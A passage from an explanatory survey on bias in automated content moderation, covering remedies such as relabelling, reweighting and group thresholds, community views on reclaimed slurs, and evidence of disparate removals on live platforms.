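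A sensible causal graph for moderation need not lead to a lottery. The lottery result assumes that changing a person's group could turn any set of features into any other, but changing an author's race would not turn a birthday greeting into a death threat. If the disallowed paths change only a post's style and not its meaning, the theorem still allows decisions based on meaning, as a platform should want. It is difficult, however, to measure meaning without also picking up style.

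The broader result about dominated policies is also hard to apply directly to moderation. A college has a fixed number of places, but a platform has no quota of posts to remove, although it has limited human reviewers. The people affected by moderation also disagree about more than how much to value diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues are still right that satisfying a fairness definition does not guarantee a good outcome. They recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences, and predicting those consequences still requires causal reasoning.

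Using a causal graph to diagnose a system avoids this objection, because a diagnosis does not restrict the platform's choice of policy. The platform can also use the graph to estimate what a correction could achieve before making it. If the direct effect of 0.5 points comes from reviewers who see names and photos, hiding profiles would save about 95 of the 380 extra posts that group B loses. Group B would still lose the other 285 until the platform changed how the system responds to dialect.

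## Choosing a correction

An investigator who knows what caused a gap can choose a correction that addresses the cause.

| Fault | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators misjudged a dialect | Relabel posts with information about the dialect | The new labels contain other mistakes |
| The sample lacks harmless uses of a term | Add or reweight examples | A few examples have too much influence |
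| The model relies on clues to the author's group | Adversarial training, or a penalty on score differences | Unstable training and more missed abuse |
| The score changes with the group named | Penalty on swapped pairs | The model misses insults that depend on the term |
| One threshold gives unequal error rates | Separate thresholds | More missed abuse from the favoured group |
| The written policy is silent or unclear | Rewrite the prompt | Explanations improve more than decisions |

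### Relabelling and rebalancing

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several remedies on about 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections in which Sap's team had found racial bias. One remedy was to relabel tweets. The researchers took AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic and had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and when the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84% on average.

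They compared relabelling with two automatic methods that leave the labels unchanged. "Debiased training" adds a second model that is given only a tweet's estimated dialect, so that the main model gains less from relying on dialect. The other method trains only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy examples teach it shortcuts.

| Training method | False positive rate on AAE | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap (points) |
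|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Training on only the hardest third of the examples reduced errors on African American English almost as much as relabelling did, but left the gap between Black and white authors nearly unchanged. A developer who measured only dialect would have thought this method had succeeded. Relabelling narrowed both gaps, although more than two thirds of the gap between authors remained.

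As in the study by Sap's team, the false positive rates depend on the original labels, and the comparison by author assumes that the groups of authors post abuse at equal rates. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their method on a real platform, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can produce toxic text. Their experiment supports correcting labels more strongly than it supports automating the correction. They recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the posts.

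Rebalancing suits a skewed sample whose labels are right. Dixon's team did it by adding harmless passages, but a developer can also reweight the existing data. Each example gets the weight

weight = (share with the term × share with the label) / share with both

In the invented training set of 10,000 comments, an identity term appeared in 120 toxic comments and 80 harmless ones. Giving the harmless ones a weight of 2.25 makes them count as 180, and giving the toxic ones a weight of about 0.17 makes them count as 20. After weighting, 10% of the comments with the term are toxic, the same share as for all comments, so the term no longer raises the score by itself. However, the larger weight also makes any oddities in the 80 harmless comments matter more.

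Reweighting helps little when the training data contains very few harmless examples. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that annotators had labelled 98% of the African American English (AAE) tweets in one popular collection toxic. Combining four collections provided more AAE tweets, but 94% of them were labelled toxic. A standard classifier trained on the combined data wrongly flagged 30.0% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 30.8% and 22.9% when trained on the two largest collections separately.

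### Changing how the model learns

In adversarial training, a second model (the adversary) tries to work out the author's dialect from the classifier's output or internal state. The classifier learns to minimise

label loss − λ × adversary's loss

so it benefits from making dialect harder to detect. The developer sets λ, which determines how much this matters compared with matching the labels. If annotators judged AAE harshly, the two aims conflict, because the classifier needs dialect to reproduce their labels. Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to use adversarial training against dialect bias had brought only small improvements, and they did not pursue it.

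A simpler method, MinDiff, penalises the classifier when its scores are distributed differently for two groups. When Halevy and colleagues tried it on the collection Zhou's team used, the false positive rate on AAE fell from 22.9% to 8.2%, but the classifier missed 53% of the toxic AAE tweets. Its average F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of toxic posts caught, fell from 0.90 to 0.43. The results varied so much across ten runs that training had probably failed completely in some.

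When the fault is a reaction to identity terms, the developer can penalise differences between swapped versions of the same sentence:

label loss + λ × average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|

Garg's team used a penalty of this kind. It helped little with terms not used in training, and it made the classifier miss some insults that depended on the term. Developers can leave sentences with such insults out of the pairs. To use the same penalty against dialect bias, they would need pairs that fluent speakers of the dialect have checked.

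Halevy and colleagues instead proposed adding a second classifier trained on AAE. A general classifier screens every tweet. If it flags one, a dialect model estimates whether the tweet is in AAE, and if so the AAE classifier makes the final decision. On the collection used for the MinDiff figures, this cut the false positive rate on AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% but raised the share of toxic AAE tweets missed from 0.1% to 1.6%. The test set contained only 17 AAE tweets labelled harmless, so the drop in false positives averages less than one tweet per run.

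The researchers also read 17 AAE tweets that the combined system had apparently misclassified in one run. In six cases, they thought the system was right and the original annotators were wrong. But two of the others were toxic tweets about Black people that the general classifier had correctly flagged. The dialect model misclassified them as AAE, and the specialist classifier then labelled them non-toxic. Making a system less likely to flag a dialect can therefore also make it less likely to flag people who mock that dialect.

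### Separate thresholds

A platform that cannot retrain its model can still set a different threshold for each group. In the numerical example, suppose the platform raises group B's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, with these results:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's harmless posts removed | 760 (4%) | 380 (2%) |
| Group B's rule-breaking posts missed | 200 (20%) | 350 (35%) |

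Both groups now have a false positive rate of 2%, but the platform misses 150 more rule-breaking posts by group B. People often argue with members of their own community, so suppose 60% of those posts attack other members of B. Group B keeps 380 more harmless posts and sees 90 more attacks on its members. The change reduces total harm only if a missed rule-breaking post is less than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful removal (380 / 150), and the people whose harmless posts stay up may not be the people under attack.

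The miss rates now also differ, at 20% for group A and 35% for group B. No threshold for B gives both a 2% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate, so the platform could equalise both rates only by making its decisions about A worse, for instance by reversing some of them at random.

Correcting the dialect penalty would be better than raising the threshold for B. Dialect markers add 3 percentage points to the removal rate of harmless posts in both groups. If relabelling eliminated that effect, the false positive rate would fall to 2.2% for B and 1.7% for A, and moderation would remove 342 fewer of B's harmless posts and 228 fewer of A's. A higher threshold for B would not help members of A who write with dialect markers, who lose 4.7% of their harmless posts.

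Separate thresholds also require the platform to know each author's group. If it used the detector from the earlier audit example, which correctly tags 80% of group B's posts and wrongly tags 5% of group A's posts as B's, B's false positive rate would fall only to about 2.4%, assuming tagging errors were unrelated to removal. The law also may not allow such thresholds.

The most recent broad test of this remedy is *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026). It applied a standard tool for setting group thresholds to models in eight evaluations, which covered areas including criminal justice, lending and health care, but not content moderation. Narla set the tool to equalise how often the models gave each group a positive prediction. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where these rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it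 in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5.

Among the larger gaps, most failures came from very small groups. One test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so their results could determine the whole measured gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The other improved when the tool chose its thresholds on data the model had not seen in training.

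Equalising rates sometimes gave poor results. One lending model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% to about 40% in every quarter. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of this increase may have come from the tool's settings, which also changed the balance between the two kinds of error. A moderation platform could equalise its false positive rates in the same way, by wrongly removing another 1,520 of group A's posts.

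Narla sensibly suggests measuring the initial gap before applying such a tool, but the cut-offs do not suit moderation. When removals are rare, even a serious disparity produces a small difference in percentage points. The platform in the example removes 5.9% of A's posts and 7.8% of B's. That 1.9-point difference would count as nearly fair, even though B's harmless posts are twice as likely to be removed.

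Setting thresholds by language is easier to defend, because the platform can see a post's language without knowing who wrote it. In a system for detecting reclaimed slurs, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) found that English needed a stricter threshold and Italian a lower one.

### Fairness checks for language models

A platform that uses someone else's language model usually cannot retrain it but can ask it to judge a post again. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a rule for when to do so. Their system, FairToT, replaces the group named in a sentence with several others and has the model estimate the probability that each version is hateful. It calculates

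risk = 0.5 × min(*v*, 0.25) / 0.25 + 0.5 × *u*

where *v* is the variance of the scores across groups for this sentence. To get *u*, the system takes each group's difference from a version with no group named, calculates how much this difference varies across sentences, and averages the results over the groups. If the risk is at least 0.35, a second prompt has the model ignore the group and score all the versions again.

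The formula would miss many unfair scores. In the paper's own example of bias, a model gives the same sentence 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. The variance of these scores is about 0.006, so with a *u* of 0.15, typical of the paper's tests on one data set, the risk is only about 0.09. To trigger the check, the model would need to give something like 0.10 to half the groups and 0.85 to the other half.

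The average variance fell from 0.113 to 0.0001 in one test, but the second prompt tells the model to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other and to adjust them in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. That pattern has a variance of 0.00007, almost exactly what Ren and colleagues report in most of their tests. Their tests show that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, both old models, can follow this instruction. They did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every hateful sentence a score near zero would also have passed.

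The trigger could still be useful with a different threshold and response. If swapping the group changes a decision, the platform can send the post to a human reviewer instead of prompting the same model to make its answers match. The check requires scoring the post again for each group tested, and it cannot detect whether the author's dialect affects the decision.

### What communities think of reclaimed slurs

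All these remedies depend on there being a correct answer for each post, and posts with reclaimed slurs may not have one. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur (the f-word) and a sexist one (the b-word). Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities completed the labelling, with six to nine people for each slur, and seven also gave interviews. The researchers recruited them through groups for people working in AI and do not claim that they represent their communities.

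The labellers judged whether each slur was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also judged whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether it should if the author did not. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

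| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. Two people read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one thought it referred to Beyoncé. Personal history mattered too. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word as a reclaimed term and associated its reclamation with gay men who are not trans. Interviewees said older people mostly use the b-word as an insult, while younger people are more likely to reclaim it.

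Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity in each post with the share of labellers who would report the post. For the n-word, Perspective was closer to the labellers who assumed an outsider had written the post (an average difference of 0.14) than to those who assumed a Black author (0.42). It gave every post containing the word at least 0.40. For the f-word the two differences were about equal, and for the b-word Perspective was slightly closer to the labels for group members. Perspective's scores are not true probabilities, so the exact differences mean little, but the contrast for the n-word is large.

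### How current systems handle them

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test Perspective and eight other systems. Four of the eight were built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) and four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). The labellers' majority view counted as the correct answer. By that standard, a system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with extra instructions.

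Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs combined. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest score was 0.04, from Llama 3. Results were best for the b-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it seems to have flagged the slurs regardless of how they were used. It was designed to check requests to chatbots, which makes this result partly excusable but is also a reason not to use it for social media.

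Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for traits such as race. A group member's friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not meet that definition, but the model often flagged such posts anyway, especially those with the n-word or f-word. Building a system for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than its general base model, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat.

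The labellers' disagreement limits what can be concluded from the kappas. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, their alpha was −0.03 for the n-word, 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, similar to the systems' results. If members of a community agree no more than chance, a majority vote of six is very unreliable, and even a good model would have difficulty matching it. The low kappa for the n-word is therefore weak evidence that the systems handle Black communities' language worst. Perspective's high scores for every post with the word, and Llama Guard 3's frequent flagging of reclaimed uses, are better evidence of over-removal.

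The researchers then rewrote the prompt to define "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and to tell the models to assume, as the labellers had, that the author belonged to the community. GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed categories, so the researchers could not adjust them this way.

Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average predicted probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. A platform could get much the same result by raising the threshold, with the same risk of missing real abuse.

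The models' written reasons changed more than their decisions. With the new prompt, the models repeated words from its definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", whatever they decided. They also lost some useful distinctions. Without the definitions, their reasons for calling the b-word reclaimed mentioned affection and playfulness, while their reasons for the n-word mentioned agency and answering hostile speech. A platform that judged the new prompt by the quality of the explanations would overestimate how much it had helped.

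### Whether to use the speaker's identity

The argument for identity-aware moderation is that a post's text sometimes doesn't show whether the post breaks the rules. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, only group B may use a slur that it has reclaimed. Suppose group A writes 4,000 posts containing the slur and group B writes 1,000. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups' posts, a system that ignores identity must either remove all 5,000, including 1,000 permitted posts, or leave up 4,000 violations.

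Suppose the platform instead uses the detector that correctly tags 80% of B's posts and wrongly tags 5% of A's as B's. The platform leaves up every post tagged B and removes the rest. This is a large improvement, with 200 permitted posts removed and 200 violations missed. But the calculation assumes that nobody changes their behaviour and that every member of B uses the slur harmlessly.

Impersonation invalidates the first assumption. Anyone can add a rainbow flag or a false claim of identity to a profile, and people who want to use the slur as an attack are the most likely to do so. If a tenth of group A's other 3,800 posts came from such profiles, missed violations would rise from 200 to 580.

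Privacy is a more serious objection. To exempt group members, the platform must ask or guess whether each author who uses the slur belongs to the group. An audit can protect privacy by reporting only group totals, but an exemption cannot, because it requires a decision about each individual. The 200 permitted posts that the platform still removes come from people the detector does not recognise as group members. These people may include gay users who have good reason not to identify themselves publicly. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection because it supports surveillance.

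Identity-based exemptions also mean unequal rules, since two people can post the same sentence and only one of them has it removed. A platform can reply that the rule is the same for everyone, for example that people may use a slur for their own community but not for someone else's. This rule is reasonable, and many people already follow it offline. But to enforce it, the platform has to decide who belongs to which community, and people it classifies wrongly will experience the rule as discrimination.

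An author's membership in a group doesn't settle what a post means either, because members also use slurs to insult each other. The low agreement among the labellers shows that a community has no single view that a platform could adopt. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) proposes a moderator model that draws on other models with information about the targeted groups, and it reports gains in accuracy and fairness. But using a single model for each community could hide disagreements within that community.

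So far there is little evidence that estimating identity improves decisions. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, from posts alone or from posts and their authors' biographies. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes one entry, a system that first learned to estimate whether an author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. On development data its F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, while a simpler model scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were not statistically significant.

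The simpler model also read the biographies, so this test shows only that adding a separate estimate of identity made no measurable improvement. The language model that supplied the training labels for that estimate marked 40% of the Italian posts as coming from affiliated authors, but only 19% of the posts contained reclaimed slurs. At least half of the posts attributed to affiliated authors therefore contained no reclaimed slurs. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that profiling users raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and they used the estimates only to train the system.

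Another option is to let users choose what they see, but a filter that hides every post containing the n-word would also hide Black users' friendly uses of it.

A better compromise is to use context the author has already made visible, such as the rest of the conversation, the forum and anything the post says about them, without estimating everyone's identity. A message to a friend that includes a reclaimed slur usually differs from one to a stranger, whoever wrote it. Chance and Chang recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and involving the communities concerned in writing the policy. On the hypothetical platform, reviewers could have to check up to 5,000 of every 100,000 posts. The platform would also have to decide whether to hide these posts until they are reviewed, which penalises group B's authors, or leave them up, which exposes group B to the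 attacks.

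## What happens on live platforms

Tests on collections of text show how a tool would judge a post, but not what happened to posts that people published. The five million queries that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent to commercial services, for example, did not remove any users' posts. On a live platform, the outcome also depends on which posts users report, what reviewers do with them and which rules the company has turned on. Outsiders can rarely see all of this, so the evidence about real removals is more limited than the evidence from tests.

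### Posts about experiencing racism

The strongest evidence concerns posts in which people describe racism they have experienced. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) examined real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform and tested five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models at the time. All five disproportionately flagged posts by targets of racism as toxic.

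Complaints of any kind tend to be negative, which could raise their scores. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a doctoral thesis that drew on millions of posts, therefore compared accounts of racial discrimination with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. The algorithms still treated the accounts of discrimination more harshly, so negativity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

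Posts about racism often name racial groups, and some repeat an insult the author heard. Classifiers overreact to both in laboratory tests, so either could be the cause here. The comparison is between topics, not dialects, so it supports the causal path from group to topic to removal but is weak evidence about African American English (AAE).

The algorithms' flags also show only how these tools would treat real posts, not how many posts the neighbourhood platform removed automatically. Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence about the platform's users, who disproportionately flagged the same kind of post for removal.

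In a follow-up experiment, just witnessing such suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it. In the thesis, people who saw it also felt more alienated from the platform. A false positive rate doesn't measure this harm, because each wrongful removal counts once, however many people notice it.

Such removals could make an unfair system look better over time by discouraging people from posting. Suppose 950 of group B's 19,000 harmless posts in the numerical example describe racism, and the platform removes 228 of these (24%) and 532 of the others (2.9%). If discouraged users then post about racism half as often, the platform removes 114 of 475 such posts and the same 532 of the others. B's false positive rate falls from 4% to 3.5%, although the system has not changed. Lee and colleagues' experiment measured how people felt, not whether they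 stopped posting, so the size of this effect on a real platform is unknown.

*How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) examined counter-stories on Reddit, in which people answer a racial stereotype with a narrative that challenges it. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 9.4% of the counter-stories as toxic, almost the same share as for posts containing the stereotypes (about 10.1%).

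These figures are not error rates, because a post can contain a stereotype without breaking a rule, and a toxicity classifier measures rudeness rather than prejudice. A threshold of 0.8 would also have flagged fewer posts of both kinds. But the result shows that a score for a single comment can be nearly useless for telling prejudice from a response to it. A moderator who could see the post being answered would have a much better chance of telling them apart.

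### When other users start the removal

A removal may not have involved a classifier. *Who Gets Flagged?* explains that platforms generally find objectionable posts through either classifiers or user reports, and that little is known about how users decide what to report.

The numerical example could also describe a platform with no biased algorithm. Suppose users report 5% of group A's harmless posts and 10% of group B's, and reviewers wrongly remove 40% of the harmless posts reported to them from either group. The platform then removes 1,520 of A's harmless posts and 760 of B's, as in the original table. Retraining a classifier would not change these numbers, and an audit of the reviewers would find that they treated both groups alike.

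Human moderators make some of the removals that look automated. In June 2020, during the protests against police violence in the United States, users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor said that moderators were deleting comments that stated "Black Lives Matter" and stifling discussion of the protests, according to BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter*. Neighbourhood volunteers do much of the moderating on Nextdoor. If the same posts had disappeared from a larger platform, the people who wrote them might well have blamed an algorithm.

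The number of reports a post receives is also a poor measure of how bad it is. Chen and Lee found that groups differed in how often they wanted the same comment removed, and that differences in how toxic they found it did not fully explain this. Women and Asian respondents, for example, asked for more removals without perceiving more toxicity. If reporting follows the same pattern, the number of reports depends on who saw a post as well as what it said.

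Lee and colleagues tested a remedy aimed at users instead of the model, rewording the platform guidelines that people consult when deciding whether a post is acceptable. The new wording made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence posts about racism. This is encouraging because a change that worked for only one political group would do little in a politically mixed neighbourhood.

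Rewording a guideline takes little work, and it could also improve the labels that a model later learns from. A platform that did this would still need to check whether users kept reporting real attacks. When Chance and Chang added a line about reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy, the model also became more lenient towards insults, and people might react the same way.

### A random sample of Twitter accounts

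Measuring how often a platform penalises a group requires data on all the group's accounts, or a random sample of them, rather than on those that complained. *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) used a random sample to study shadowbans, in which a platform temporarily hides or demotes an account or its posts without telling the user. The study checked a stratified random sample of about 25,000 American Twitter accounts at several points in 2020 and 2021.

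Shadowbans on Twitter were relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to have one, and verified accounts were less likely. These findings cover the behaviour and status of accounts, not the race, age or gender of their owners. The rates are out of date because Twitter, now X, has since changed its owner and many of its rules. The method would still work on any platform where outsiders can detect shadowbans.

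Even this sample would be small for comparing groups. Suppose the platform shadowbans 1.5% of a group that makes up 13% of the sample, and 1% of everyone else. The group would have 3,250 accounts and about 49 shadowbans. A standard test would have only about a 61% chance of detecting the difference, even if the researchers knew which group each user belonged to.

Comparing only accounts with the same verification status could also hide part of a gap between groups. If a platform verifies fewer people from group B, and verification protects against shadowbans, the estimate would leave out the part of the gap that comes from verification. Whether that part should count as unfair is the same question as for any other path in the causal graph.

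### Facebook's internal research

Companies have data that outsiders lack, including which accounts they disabled and why. In mid-2019, researchers at Facebook studied proposed rules for the system that automatically removed Instagram accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm*, which summarises an NBC News investigation. They found that users whose activity suggested that they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled than users who seemed to be white. Two current employees and one former employee gave NBC this figure, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*.

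The employees said managers told them to stop researching racial bias in the system and not to share the findings with colleagues. Alex Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had "ignored research". The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* reports that the company also called the original methodology flawed.

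The 50% figure comes from a test of proposed rules, though people often take it to describe Instagram as it was actually used. According to The Daily Beast, Instagram later adopted the rules in an altered form, which the company did not let its researchers test. Those alterations may have narrowed the gap, widened it or had no effect on it.

The company may be right about at least one flaw in the method. Inferring race from activity exaggerates the gap if the same activity also makes the system more likely to disable an account. But that would be a reason to do a better study, and the employees say managers stopped the research.

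A ratio of disabled accounts also doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong. In the numerical example, the platform removes 5.9% of group A's posts. Suppose it removed 1.5 times that share of B's, or 8.85%. If 5% of B's posts broke the rules, as in A, and the platform caught 80% of those, it would be removing 5.1% of B's harmless posts, compared with 2% of A's. But if 8.8% of B's posts broke the rules, identical error rates for both groups would produce the same ratio. The researchers would have needed to review a sample of the disabled accounts to know which case was closer to the truth.

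A second set of documents concerned the targets of abuse. In December 2020, the Independent reported, drawing partly on the Washington Post, that Facebook's algorithms had rated comments such as "white men are stupid" as being as bad as antisemitic or racist slurs (Smith, 2020). The documents indicated that these "race-blind" policies had made the company more vigilant about removing slurs against white users, while it deleted posts by people of colour. If so, Facebook was giving people of colour too little protection from abuse while also removing too many of their posts.

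Facebook's engineers responded by trying to make the system better at automatically removing the worst content, including slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. The Independent reported that the change would mean about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 mild insults and 50 vicious slurs, and each slur does 50 times as much harm as an insult. A system that removes 900 of the insults and 15 of the slurs catches 87% of the offending posts but prevents only 47% of the harm. If the insults mostly target white people and the slurs mostly target Black people, the system protects white people far better, even though its rule does not mention race and its overall catch rate is high.

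Thakur (2026) argues in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* that platforms cannot treat people fairly by treating them identically when society does not. The essay relies on the same news reports, so it adds an argument but no independent evidence. One objection is that a platform that protects some races more than others has to rank them, and people in the lower-ranked groups will call that discrimination. Facebook could avoid much of this problem by ranking kinds of abuse instead. A rule that treats any slur as worse than any remark about stupidity would have applied to everyone and still shifted enforcement towards the attacks that Black users received.

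Leaked research deserves more weight than complaints because it draws on internal data. But employees and journalists choose what to release, and the company may have later results that contradict the leaked findings or make the company look worse. Without the data and the full methods, nobody outside the company can check either account.

### What users remember having lost

Surveys can reach people whose posts are no longer online. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people about posts and accounts that platforms had removed. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people each reported more removals than other participants.

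Platforms removed different kinds of posts from the three groups. Conservatives described losing offensive posts, misinformation, posts about Covid, adult material and hate speech. Transgender people had often lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms called "adult", posts about transgender or queer issues, and criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people. Black participants' removed posts were often about racism or racial justice.

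Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms often applied their rules correctly when they removed conservatives' content, whereas the content removed from transgender and Black people often concerned their identities and either followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Groups can therefore have similar numbers of removals for different reasons, and an excess of removals does not by itself prove bias against any group.

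The conclusion depends on participants' descriptions of their posts, though, and people seldom describe their own posts as abusive. The researchers had to judge from these descriptions whether a post probably broke a rule, which is arguably hardest for categories such as Covid misinformation, where the rules themselves were in dispute. The finding about Black users is more secure because it agrees with Lee and colleagues' evidence from real posts.

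Memory also affects the totals. If platforms removed a post from 10% of the people in each of two groups, but 80% of those affected in one group remembered it and only 50% in the other, the survey would show rates of 8% and 5%. People who feel that a platform is hostile to them may remember removals better. The survey also misses shadowbans that people never noticed.

How much people post matters even more. If a platform wrongly removes 2% of everyone's harmless posts, someone who writes 20 such posts a year has a 33% chance of losing at least one, and someone who writes 60 has a 70% chance. A survey that asks only whether a person has ever lost a post would find a large gap between frequent and occasional posters, even though the error rate is the same for both.

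### The LGBTQ accounts suspended in 2026

In late November 2026, the advocacy group Repro Uncensored said that Meta had suspended more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts in a week, according to Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*. The accounts included those of businesses and advocacy organisations in several parts of the world, and apparently none had broken Meta's rules. The group was circulating a petition about the suspensions with GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group. Assigned Media, a trans news site that campaigns on these issues, reports no answer from Meta. Meta's general reply to criticism that month, that its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers, does not explain why any of these accounts were suspended.

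Similar complaints had come from San Francisco in September. *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) describes leather bars, kink clubs and queer nonprofits whose Instagram accounts disappeared, some with tens of thousands of followers and years of event listings. Some accounts came back within a day, others only after a public outcry, and some never did. Owners were especially worried about losing their pages just before the Folsom Street Fair, when more than 200,000 people were expected in the city.

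The harm to these businesses is real whatever caused it. The restored accounts are good evidence of individual mistakes, because a platform that reinstates an account within a day has probably decided that the suspension was wrong. Reinstatement after an outcry is also a reason to worry about smaller accounts, whose owners may have no local newspaper to report their case.

But the number fifty has no denominator, so it can't show whether Meta wrongly suspends LGBTQ accounts at a higher rate than others. Suppose LGBTQ people and organisations have five million accounts, and Meta wrongly suspends one in every 100,000 accounts of any kind each week. Fifty wrongful suspensions a week would then be expected without any discrimination. But if Repro Uncensored hears of only a tenth of the cases, the real number would be 500, ten times the expected number. A petition that encourages more people to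 come forward would also raise the count even if the rate of suspensions stayed the same.

Comparing similar accounts would help more than collecting additional complaints. A leather bar's photographs may trigger rules about sexual content that apply to any venue, so the bar should be compared with straight nightclubs and lingerie shops that post similar images. Assigned Media also mentions suspensions of reproductive health, pro-Palestinian and anti-fascist accounts, and of the No Kings protest movement's account on a day of nationwide demonstrations. These cases could reflect bias against several groups, coordinated reports from hostile users, or a general rise in errors that advocacy groups notice mainly among their own members.

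The complaints also do not show whether a person or a machine made each decision. At Meta, people handle appeals against disabled accounts, so a machine may have suspended a bar's account and a person may have refused to restore it. Some laws now require platforms to disclose whether a decision was automated, but this disclosure does not show what the system reacted to.

Researchers who study claims of political censorship have the same difficulty. When the US Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples, Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?* predicted that the agency would receive hundreds or thousands of anecdotes, many of them anonymous, and that its staff would probably be unable to verify them. Complaints about LGBTQ accounts should meet the same standard as complaints from conservatives. Such complaints can show an investigator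 where to look, but they can't establish a difference in rates.

### Which laboratory findings hold in use

The evidence from platforms supports some of the laboratory findings much better than others.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from live platforms | Confirmed in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools flag harmless posts that discuss a group or quote abuse | Five algorithms tested on real posts, users' own flags and survey reports | Largely |
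| Tools miss abuse that contains no obvious insult | Perspective's scores for Reddit posts | Partly |
| Systems protect some targets better than others | Facebook's internal documents | Partly |
| Classifiers penalise AAE | The Instagram test, which did not isolate dialect | No |
| Models react to an author's name or photo | None from live decisions | No |
| Systems misjudge reclaimed slurs | No measured rate of wrongful removals | No |
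| Tools respond less to attacks on people's age | None from live decisions | No |

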